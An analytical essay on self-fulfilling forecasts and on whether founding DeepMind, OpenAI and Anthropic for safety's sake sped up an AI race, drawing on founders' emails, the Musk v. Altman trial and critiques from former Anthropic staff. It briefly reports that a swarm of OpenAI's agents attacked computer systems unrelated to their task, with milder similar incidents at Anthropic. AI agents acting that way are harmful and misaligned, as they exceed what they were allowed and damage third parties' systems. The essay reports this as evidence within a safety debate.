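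Each correction was a sensible response to the data, and at 20% nothing in the new data suggests a mistake. Perdomo and colleagues call such a prediction performatively stable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable predictions to echo chambers, because the evidence they produce gives no reason to revise them. A widely believed forecast of an AI race could become stable in the same way, with each laboratory hurrying because it expects the others to.

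Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can always find predictions that match the outcomes on average, even if people react abruptly to them. But this is a weak standard, because a forecaster whose predictions help shape the outcomes can pass every such test and still explain none of the differences between cases.

A model's accuracy can hide the harm caused by using it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. Its model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy.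 But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is now withholding it from the patients it helped most.

Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When everyone received treatment, 70 of the first group and 50 of the second survived for six months. Under the new policy, 70 and 30 survive. Twenty more people die within six months, but the model scores higher on a standard measure of accuracy, the chance that it rates a random survivor above a random non-survivor, counting ties as half. This rises from 60% to 70% because the two groups' survival rates now differ more.

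A different test, which compares the model's probabilities with the results, would show that something had changed. The model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 50% chance of survival, and only 30% survived. But the probabilities would also fail to match the results if the new policy had saved lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model's probabilities are right both before and after a hospital starts using it, then either the treatments did not change or the changes made no difference. If using a model improves survival, some of its probabilities must therefore become wrong.

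Their proofs cover a simple setting, in which the model uses one yes-or-no fact about each patient and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. In this setting, hospitals can also make the opposite mistake of abandoning a helpful model. If a model directs an effective treatment to high-risk patients, those patients no longer fare so badly, so the model may look less accurate and a hospital that watches only the accuracy score might stop using it. No accuracy score can measure the effect of using the predictions. To measure it, the researchers recommend giving the model to some doctors at random and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients.

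### When anyone can act alone

Information can also do harm by giving more people a reason to act. Suppose ten potential founders all know that AGI is coming and want to make it safer. In the earlier invented case, starting a laboratory helped only if the chance of drawing in rivals was below about 38%. Suppose the true chance is 60%, so nobody should start one. The founders' estimates of this chance are right on average, but they vary independently, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.

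Each founder then has about a 7.5% chance of making an estimate low enough to justify going ahead. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is 54%. This can happen even if no founder is reckless or selfish, because the one who acts is the one with the most optimistic estimate. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that it may apply to AI development, with the least cautious actor determining the outcome.

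The curse is weaker if the founders share the same information and so make similar errors, or if they know about each other, since a founder who hears that nine well-informed people have rejected the same plan has good reason to recheck their own estimate. If the founders could estimate more accurately how rivals will react, so that the standard deviation of their errors fell to 10 points, the chance that someone goes ahead would drop from 54% to about 15%. But if a better forecast of when AGI will arrive persuades ten more people to consider starting a laboratory, and their estimates are as rough as the first ten founders' original ones, the chance that someone starts one rises from 54% to 79%.

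## Did founding DeepMind and OpenAI for safety's sake start the race they were meant to prevent?

The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI are the closest real examples of the imagined founder whose careful laboratory may draw in rivals. Several of them had said that AGI could destroy humanity, and some of their backers had learned to fear it from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who now wants a worldwide halt to AGI research. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted that Yudkowsky had "got many of us interested in AGI", had helped DeepMind find funding and had been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". Altman was partly teasing, and suggested a Nobel Peace Prize for Yudkowsky. But the philosopher Émile P. Torres takes the remark seriously in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, and argues that without people like Yudkowsky there would probably be no AGI race today.

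### DeepMind's first investors

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 with the explicit goal of building AGI. Legg had known Yudkowsky's ideas for years. He had written for a mailing list that Yudkowsky started in 2001, and later for LessWrong, Yudkowsky's online forum. Yudkowsky, the investor Peter Thiel and the engineer Ray Kurzweil had founded the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on the promise and dangers of AGI, where Hassabis and Legg spoke in 2010. Afterwards Hassabis went to Thiel's house and asked for money, and Thiel invested $1.85 million, according to Salon.

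Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested in DeepMind the following year. Yudkowsky's blog posts had persuaded him that AGI might wipe out humanity, and he has called it "by far the biggest risk" of the century. Funding a company that was trying to build AGI was compatible with that fear, since an investor can gain some say in how a company handles safety. But the early investors no longer had a stake after Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

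DeepMind is a weak example of a laboratory founded for safety's sake. Legg wrote in 2011 that AGI was his "number 1 risk for this century", which shows that at least one founder foresaw the danger, but not that he started the company because of it. The goals of the people around DeepMind are also unclear. The stated topics of Yudkowsky's mailing list included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", the moment when AI begins to redesign itself and rapidly becomes superintelligent. Helping DeepMind may have backfired for Tallinn, but it did not for anyone who wanted AGI sooner.

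Their help seems to have been hard to replace. Few investors took AGI seriously in 2010, and Torres thinks that without the conference DeepMind might not have got going, "or at least not when it did". A delayed start is much more plausible than DeepMind never starting.

### Two fears behind OpenAI

According to Benjamin Hoffman's 2017 essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, the arguments of Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom also persuaded Elon Musk that AI was dangerous, but Musk thought a colony on Mars might serve as a refuge. Hassabis, visiting Musk's rocket factory, replied that AI would follow people to Mars.

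Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) set out in full the worry that an AI might improve itself so fast that nobody could correct its goals in time. According to a reader's comment on *OpenAI email archives*, a collection of the founders' correspondence, Musk and Altman both read the book and met Bostrom in 2015. This is weak evidence of how much the book influenced them. The correspondence contains far more about Google. In a television interview quoted in another comment, Musk said that OpenAI existed because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, did not take AI safety seriously enough.

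On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". The technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, and researchers would earn what start-ups pay. A month later he added that "safety should be a first-class requirement".

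Altman's argument is incomplete because it forecasts only whether AGI would come. Even if nobody could stop AGI, a new competitor could change how soon it arrived and how carefully people built it, so his proposal also needed a forecast of how one more laboratory would affect the others.

In November 2015, according to Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, Musk wrote that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term threat to human existence, "then action should follow belief". He suggested calling the lab Freemind, as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach".

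The founders feared both that AI would escape human control and that a single company or person would control it. Spreading AI widely helps with the second problem but may make the first worse by putting the technology in more hands. OpenAI's launch announcement on 11 December 2015 promised to benefit humanity as a whole and to spread AI as broadly as possible, which mainly addresses the fear of monopoly.

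### What the trial showed about motive

Much of this correspondence became public because Musk sued. He left OpenAI's board in 2018, and in 2024 he accused Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the company of betraying its nonprofit mission. The trial began in Oakland, California, in April 2026. On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Their verdict was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted it and dismissed the claims. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reports that the jurors had answered questions only about the three-year time limit. Musk announced an appeal.

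The court did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. Judge Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that the trial was not about AI's safety risks, so the court would not have ruled on whether OpenAI had made AI more dangerous.

Musk and Altman both testified that they had meant well in founding OpenAI. SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI's Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial* reports that Musk said he had wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, which then had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent". He said he could have founded a for-profit company but chose not to "for the public good". Altman testified that OpenAI began partly because its founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

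Each also accused the other of wanting control. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Altman said Musk had pushed for a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla, and had wanted control to pass to his children after his death. According to Ortutay's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* (2026), Musk agreed that he had sought a majority stake and four of seven board seats, but said that new shareholders would have diluted his share over time. OpenAI's side replied that there was no assurance of this.

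The emails are better evidence than the testimony because the founders wrote them before they had a lawsuit to win. But they aren't neutral, since Altman was trying to recruit Musk in 2015 and had every reason to stress what Musk cared about. The public statements are weaker still, because Musk wrote that the whole point of the launch announcement was "to attract top talent".

In September 2017, the founders were discussing a for-profit company. Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", so it was a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. In the same message, they asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. Musk replied that he'd had enough.

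The founders could have wanted control and still sincerely feared AGI, because someone who thinks AGI could ruin the world and trusts nobody else with it will want to be in charge. But their wish for control makes it hard to say that the fear caused the founding of OpenAI. Altman and Musk had both built careers on ambitious companies, and a commenter on the email collection suspects that Musk would have found some other reason to build AGI himself if Page had been more careful. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI risk, says more bluntly, "It's power," in Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*.

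OpenAI therefore only partly meets the second of the three conditions, that the actor took the action because of the prediction. Fear of AI, and of Google having it, shaped OpenAI's nonprofit structure, its promises about safety and its choice of Google as the rival to oppose. But nobody can show that Musk and Altman would have stayed out of AI development without that fear.

The first condition gives a mixed result too. Both men had warned publicly of the danger by 2015, and they were right that AI would become powerful and important. Their narrower prediction, that Google would win alone unless someone opposed it, can't be tested because they did oppose it. Musk's later forecasts were poor. In December 2018, ten months after leaving OpenAI's board, he put the chance that it would be relevant to the contest with Google at "0%. Not 1%", unless it changed dramatically and raised billions of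 dollars a year. OpenAI did go on to raise billions, and it soon led the field.

### Warnings that the founders heard

*Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which Scott Alexander published on Slate Star Codex six days after OpenAI's launch, objected to the company's case for openness. Altman had said that many AIs in many hands would keep any single bad actor in check. Alexander thought this missed the harder problem of whether anyone could control a superhuman AI. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. If they are otherwise evenly matched, Dr. Amoral wins because skipping the tests saves time. The best hope is that the best researchers join Dr. Good and build a lead. But if Dr. Good then publishes everything, Dr. Amoral can download the plans and switch the machine on.

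Alexander explicitly assumes that AI would go from feeble to superhuman very quickly and that controlling it would be hard. If progress were slow and control easy, openness would be a sensible guard against monopoly. He thought the founders were risking extinction to avoid much smaller evils.

A second blogger reached a similar view nine days later. *Will OpenAI inadvertently create the problem it is trying to solve* (2015) compares open AI research to giving everyone the plans for a nuclear bomb and hoping the good people with bombs will outnumber the bad.

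The founders read Alexander's warning. On 2 January 2016, a sender whose name is redacted in the court papers emailed Musk a link to it, and Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues. Sutskever answered within the hour. He wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment, but that it would "make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI, and Musk replied "Yup".

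OpenAI did become less open. By 2020 it was licensing its strongest language model, GPT-3, exclusively to Microsoft instead of giving it away. This change addressed the part of the warning about publishing dangerous plans, but not the part about speed.

In his essay, Hoffman argued that DeepMind had been so far ahead that it could have stopped to check its work when it came close to something dangerous, and that it lost this freedom once it had a credible competitor. However dangerous DeepMind was on its own, he wrote, the rivalry "makes them more dangerous, not less". Similarly, in the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the leader takes full precautions only when its lead is large.

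Hoffman also argued that if neither company's research led towards superintelligence, OpenAI would do harm by absorbing money and attention. Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, had just given OpenAI its largest grant ever in return for a board seat for its director, Holden Karnofsky. The grant was larger than its recent grants to four organisations working on AI risk combined. Hoffman had asked many people in the AI risk community about OpenAI, and none would defend its founding plan as their own opinion.

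These essays show that people could foresee the danger, and the founders knew of it. In April 2016, Musk told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that he hoped OpenAI was not "paving the road to hell with good intentions". But the warnings were less exact than they look now. Hoffman is remembered for predicting the race, but he thought it less likely than the possibility that OpenAI's work was not relevant to superintelligence. Alexander had heard from people in the field that competition was already intensifying before OpenAI appeared, and to him the new laboratory looked like "an act of desperation" by people who were losing a race.

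### Would there have been a race anyway?

OpenAI was competing with DeepMind before it had even opened. On the morning of the launch Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to the whole team. The next day OpenAI raised each founding researcher's salary by $100,000, from $175,000 to $275,000. Musk had already insisted on announcing a $1 billion commitment instead of $100 million, to avoid "sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. (He eventually gave about $38 million.)

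In February 2016 Musk wrote in an email that he wanted to give OpenAI "a high sense of urgency" and warned that without the best people "we will get whipped by Deepmind". By December he was wondering whether the nonprofit structure had been a mistake, because it made people less urgent. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, whom Musk had hired away from OpenAI to Tesla, pointed out that a laboratory too poor to compete with Google, but still publishing its research, might be "making things worse" by giving Google its advances for free. Karpathy favoured attaching OpenAI to Tesla and using Tesla's revenue to compete properly, and nobody in the exchange proposed competing less.

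To raise money, OpenAI created a profit-making arm in 2019 and took investment from Microsoft. Altman told Musk in 2020 that there was no way to rival DeepMind "without many billions of dollars". In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought the technology to the public and showed investors how large the market might be. Google, which had kept its own chatbot from general release, announced a competing product within about ten weeks. Former OpenAI staff had by then founded Anthropic, and Musk started xAI in 2023. Hoffman had seen one clear leader in 2015, but by 2023 there were at least four serious competitors, three of which traced back to OpenAI.

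That is a strong case that OpenAI sped up the race. Torres's larger claim, that there would otherwise have been no race at all, needs more evidence. A list of who met whom and who paid whom shows that these people contributed to the race, but not that nobody else would have started one.

There are good reasons to think somebody would have started the race even without OpenAI. Google researchers invented the transformer in 2017. Large technology companies were also bidding for AI researchers in OpenAI's first months. According to Brockman's notes from February 2016, Google was paying one scientist $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year, Facebook had verbally offered another about $1.25 million, and Apple was offering people $550,000 in cash. OpenAI's arrival may have pushed up some of these offers, but the companies also expected AI to improve their products. Once language models could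 write passable essays and computer code, some company would probably have sold one to the public.

The harm a new entrant does depends on how many rivals there would have been without it. As a rough illustration, take the race model's earlier example of bitter enemies with public capabilities. A team with no rivals has no reason to skimp on safety, so a second team raises the risk of disaster from zero to 42%, but a sixth raises it only from 67% to 72%. If DeepMind would otherwise have kept a long lead, as Hoffman believed, founding OpenAI was a disaster for safety. If Facebook, Microsoft and others would soon have joined anyway, OpenAI made a bad situation slightly worse, or perhaps brought it about a few years early.

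The second of these seems more likely. A few years could still matter a great deal, since Hoffman and Alexander both thought safety research needed time. In OpenAI's favor, some of its early staff did serious safety research, including Paul Christiano, whom Hoffman praises. But they could probably have done it at DeepMind, so OpenAI deserves only a little credit for it.

Whether founding OpenAI backfired also depends on which of its founders' fears we judge it by. They feared a Google monopoly and wanted someone else to lead. OpenAI has largely succeeded on that count, since several companies now compete with Google, though a handful of companies still hold most of the power over AI. The founders also feared that careless people would rush to build something they couldn't control, and there the plan has probably backfired, though nobody has measured by how much. Altman's first email to Musk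 mentioned only Google, and safety entered the plan a month later.

### The board dismisses Altman

OpenAI's founders meant its board to act as a brake. In 2015 Altman planned to write into the bylaws that nobody could release technology that might endanger humanity without the board's consent, and he called a proposed safety board the "second key". On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman as chief executive. In its public statement, it accused him of not being consistently candid with its members, saying this made it hard for them to do their job. The statement did not mention any particular danger from AI.

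Brockman and Sutskever had already told Altman in their 2017 message that they hadn't "been able to fully trust" his judgements, because his stated reasons kept changing. As a board member in 2023, Sutskever voted to dismiss him. At the trial, Musk's lawyers used testimony from Sutskever, the former director Helen Toner and others to attack Altman's honesty. Altman answered that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

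Altman's dismissal lasted less than a week. In texts shown in court, Altman repeatedly pleaded to attend board meetings, and the directors refused. OpenAI also talked to Anthropic about a merger, which might have eased the race a little. Meanwhile, almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman got his job back, and Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had voted to remove him, lost their board seats.

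The OpenAI board's firing of Sam Altman in November 2023 is a clearer backfire than the company's founding, though a smaller one. The directors wanted a board that could oversee its chief executive. If they had not acted, Toner and McCauley would still have had their two votes at the end of that week. They might have lost them later for other reasons, so the lasting damage is harder to judge. The firing is also a poor example of an accurate AI forecast backfiring, because the directors were judging a person. If they made a forecast that mattered, they wrongly predicted that the company would accept their decision.

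During the 2017 quarrel over control of OpenAI, Musk told Brockman and Sutskever that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, arguing that once OpenAI was on track to build AGI, the company would matter much more than any individual. Musk's view proved closer to the truth in 2023, when the board had the legal right to decide who ran the company but the staff overruled it by threatening to leave.

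## Has Anthropic made the race safer or faster?

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders neglected safety, and did not trust those leaders with such a powerful technology. Some former employees also mention personal conflict between Altman and Dario Amodei. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, and most of its early staff came from the AI safety community. By the time Anthropic went public in November 2026, in the largest initial public offering on record, some prominent members of that community saw the company as a threat.

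### The argument for a careful competitor

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the reasoning behind the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He had worked on AI's risks since 2016 and believed their size depended on how people built the technology. A company that built it carefully could therefore make other companies' AI safer as well as its own. It would publish safety methods for others to adopt, and its good practices would attract talented people, so rivals would have to match those practices. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". His stated goal is for AI to be less dangerous with Anthropic in the world than without it.

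In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gives a reason for not staying out. Refusing to build the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. The case for Anthropic rests on four claims, and any of them could be false even if the others are true:

1. Other developers will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does.
2. Research on AI safety needs the most capable models.
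3. A careful company at the frontier pulls its rivals towards better practice.
4. The good that this does outweighs the harm of speeding up the race.

Others would almost certainly have built powerful AI without Anthropic. OpenAI and DeepMind were already competing in 2021, with funding from Microsoft and Google. But that doesn't establish how soon or how carefully they would have built it, and Altman's case for founding OpenAI had the same gap.

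The argument that safety research needs capable models has become more convincing with time. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree. He compares slowing down to study their risks with studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and researchers who can study only small models miss much of this. But if researchers could learn so little from the models of 2023, Anthropic's early years at the frontier mainly put it in a good position to study later ones. Researchers also need only access to a strong model, which a company can give to outsiders. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's.

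### What rivals copied

The best evidence that Anthropic influenced other companies' safety practices is its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy described dangerous abilities a model might develop and the safeguards each would require. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. It adds that these frameworks became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

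Many of the copies are less strict, and many include nothing about withdrawing a dangerous model from use. METR, an independent group that tests AI models, also helped develop the idea and might otherwise have persuaded another company to go first. Still, lawmakers probably found it easier to require something a leading company had already accepted.

Amodei says smaller practices spread through recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), likes the method but worries that some candidates praise the practice only to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate its importance. Outsiders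 can't easily check how often a rival changed its policy for this reason.

In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), former Anthropic employee Shaya Zarkesh credits the company with valuable work on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), though he is no longer confident that the world is better off because the company exists. Other critics argue that none of this work was a big enough breakthrough to justify speeding up the race. Many of the researchers, like OpenAI's early safety staff, could have done similar work elsewhere.

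None of this shows that Anthropic had to be in front. Amodei writes that the Race to the Top works better from the lead, but he concedes in a footnote that it still works to some extent from behind, and he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz therefore thinks the company chose the wrong trade-off. By racing both to the top and to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), it induces its rivals to do both, when it could have set an example from second place.

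### The promise to pause

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised that if its models outgrew its safeguards, it would stop training stronger ones until the safeguards caught up. The original wording, as quoted by PC Gamer, was that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

Anthropic's promise always had an exception. At first the company could loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many readers still took the promise as binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

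On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the danger to society depends on every developer. If a careful one paused while the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but moved some stricter ones to a list of recommendations for the whole industry, including security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing its models. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

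This argument applies the founding theory to a new decision. If the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, then a promise that might remove it from the frontier is dangerous. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, pausing alone while others continued without strong safeguards, had not yet arisen, which means it withdrew the promise before anyone could see whether the company would keep it.

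Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it, with reservations. They had never thought it likely that Anthropic would pause. The old rule also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, because doing so would have triggered a costly pause. In exchange, Anthropic promised regular reports on the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally. But other companies had modelled their policies on Anthropic's, so its example could lower standards as well as raise them, and Williams and Freund feared that some companies would use the retreat as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its word.

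Nine months later Anthropic slowed down anyway. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it also moved more than 100 technical employees from improving model capabilities to safety projects. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

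The six-week delay shows that a leading company can slow down a little without waiting for its rivals. It is weaker evidence about a real pause, because six weeks is short and the old promise had no time limit. The delay may not even have been costly, since Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

### How much faster?

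Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training methods, and was leading a research infrastructure team when he left in about August 2026. By his account, the company was at first unsure whether to try to make models more capable at all. It then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up. Later it came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as desirable. Zarkesh was there for only the later part of this history.

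By July 2026 Anthropic's models ranked at the top of most independent benchmarks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors, and that this was happening at Anthropic too. In October the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin published a list of complaints about the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list, which includes deals for $500 billion of compute and the fact that Claude, Anthropic's model, now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. Amodei answered that these were ordinary business and predated his call for a slowdown.

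Zarkesh also describes two indirect effects. Chinese developers can train their models on Claude's outputs, a shortcut called distillation, so an advance in Claude helps them too. Anthropic's progress also pressures OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improvement.

Nobody has measured how many months all this shortened the race by. OpenAI and Google had strong commercial reasons to automate their own research, and Chinese developers could have distilled other American models instead. Some critics in the effective altruism movement think that founding a competitor shortened the time available so much that nothing good the company did later could make up for it. That is a strong claim about a company that joined a race already under way. It also depends on what the founders would have done otherwise. If they had stayed at OpenAI, the company might have moved faster and built a longer lead,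 but it would also have kept seven people who cared enough about safety to resign over it.

### One employer for a whole field

Anthropic's success also changed the AI safety community. In 2024 the company probably already employed more of the field's talent than any other organisation. A researcher who helped set out the original idea of scaling policies estimated that by April 2026 it employed a clear majority, weighted by skill. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes moving from leading a team that investigated how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be to helping design Claude's character. Holden Karnofsky, who once held Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board, led the work on the policy that dropped Anthropic's promise to pause.

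This concentration helps if Anthropic is right about the main questions in AI safety, because safer methods may need a rich company behind them. If it is wrong, many of the people best able to notice its mistakes work there and own its shares.

Other members of the community thought the estimate exaggerated how dependent the field had become. They found it plausible for technical research, where access to strong models matters most, but not for policy or forecasting. Independent critics are easy to find. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed.

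### The disputes of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models, mostly at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 7 September 2026. His resignation post accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said that OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race".

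Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before he would have received any shares in the company. This makes his sincerity hard to doubt, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. But he said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its rivals. He feared it would, because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. His resignation is therefore evidence of the pressure inside Anthropic, not of harm it had already done.

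Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* a few days later. He cited the speed of progress and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. He proposed that all frontier companies admit independent evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Karpf (2026) reported in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Karpf also pointed out that the company asking for a slowdown was winning the race, and argued that Amodei should not be the one to set its pace.

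The broadest attack came on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, using its reputation for safety to win over investors and staff, quietly weakening its pledges, and lobbying for rules that suit it. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people signed within a week.

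Anthropic did weaken its pledges, though not very quietly, since it published the new policy with its reasons. The number of signatures is little evidence of whether the company has made AI more dangerous, because the signers rarely agree on anything about AI, as Constantin (2026) notes in *'Not a safe AI company'*. They include Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible and so is unlikely to object to Anthropic speeding up its development.

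Anthropic's fullest defence is Amodei's October reply to Calvin. He listed safety decisions that had cost the company commercially, including supporting California's AI law when regulation was unpopular, adopting strict safeguards against biological weapons, delaying a model called Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He accepted that some of Calvin's examples were mistakes. Mowshowitz agreed that these decisions were expensive but thought that circumstances had forced several of them. Such sacrifices are good evidence that the company means what it says, but they don't show whether its rivals became safer or merely faster.

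### The trap that Zarkesh describes

In his letter, published on 26 November, Zarkesh accepts that Anthropic's founders were sincere and that its employees are unusually altruistic. But he worries that people who think their company is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, so each compromise that keeps it ahead also looks altruistic.

Invented figures show how the reasoning works. Suppose that the first superintelligent AI has a 10% chance of causing a disaster if Anthropic builds it and a 30% chance if a rival does. If Anthropic has one chance in four of being first, the overall risk is 25%. If it hurries and raises that chance to one in two, the risk falls to 20%. In general,

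risk = q × s + (1 − q) × r

where q is the chance that Anthropic is first, s is the risk from its AI and r is the risk from a rival's. As long as s is smaller than r and neither changes, every increase in q makes the world safer. Someone who reasons this way will always find another reason to hurry.

But if rivals hurry in response and everyone takes less care, the risks s and r might both rise by 6 points. The overall risk would then be 26%, higher than before Anthropic sped up, even if Anthropic were still the safest developer.

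The benefit of hurrying also depends on how dangerous the rivals are. If r is really 15%, the same speedup lowers the risk by only 1.25 points instead of 5, and a 2-point rise in everyone's risk would more than cancel that. Zarkesh thinks this gives Anthropic an incentive to keep a low opinion of its competitors, because the more charitably its staff view OpenAI, the harder it is to justify their own speed. He adds that people who have built their identity around doing good find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful. He says he did not see the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he had left.

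Coxon similarly described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pressing ahead. After the White House published an agreement with AI companies this autumn, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei later agreed that Anthropic could have handled the remark better. He denies that the Race to the Top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Yet he rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", which applies the same reasoning to countries.

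Zarkesh's account is one person's, and people who quit have their own reasons to believe they chose well. He felt surer he had been right to leave after hundreds of conversations outside the company, according to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026). He also grants that Anthropic's distrust of OpenAI has historical causes. Some of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because of that distrust, and OpenAI's board later dismissed Altman for a lack of candour.

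Zarkesh thinks the distrust does most harm when companies need to agree on a slower pace. OpenAI recently published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text. Laboratories normally guard these figures closely, and OpenAI had no assurance that others would publish theirs. Zarkesh calls this "a true olive branch", though he allows that OpenAI may expect to benefit from limits based on this measure, and that the measure is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. He criticised Amodei for giving the disclosure a single sentence in an essay, and said it is hard to lead by example after alienating the people you wanted to influence. Altman did welcome Amodei's September proposal, so the distrust has not prevented all cooperation.

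### What could show the belief to be wrong

Anthropic's belief that it is the safest developer would be much easier to test if the same evaluators worked inside every frontier company and published comparable results. The belief would be false if OpenAI's or Google's safeguards proved as good as Anthropic's and their serious incidents as rare. People now mostly compare what companies choose to disclose. The OpenAI swarm counts in Anthropic's favour, but one bad incident at a rival is weak evidence of how often such incidents happen.

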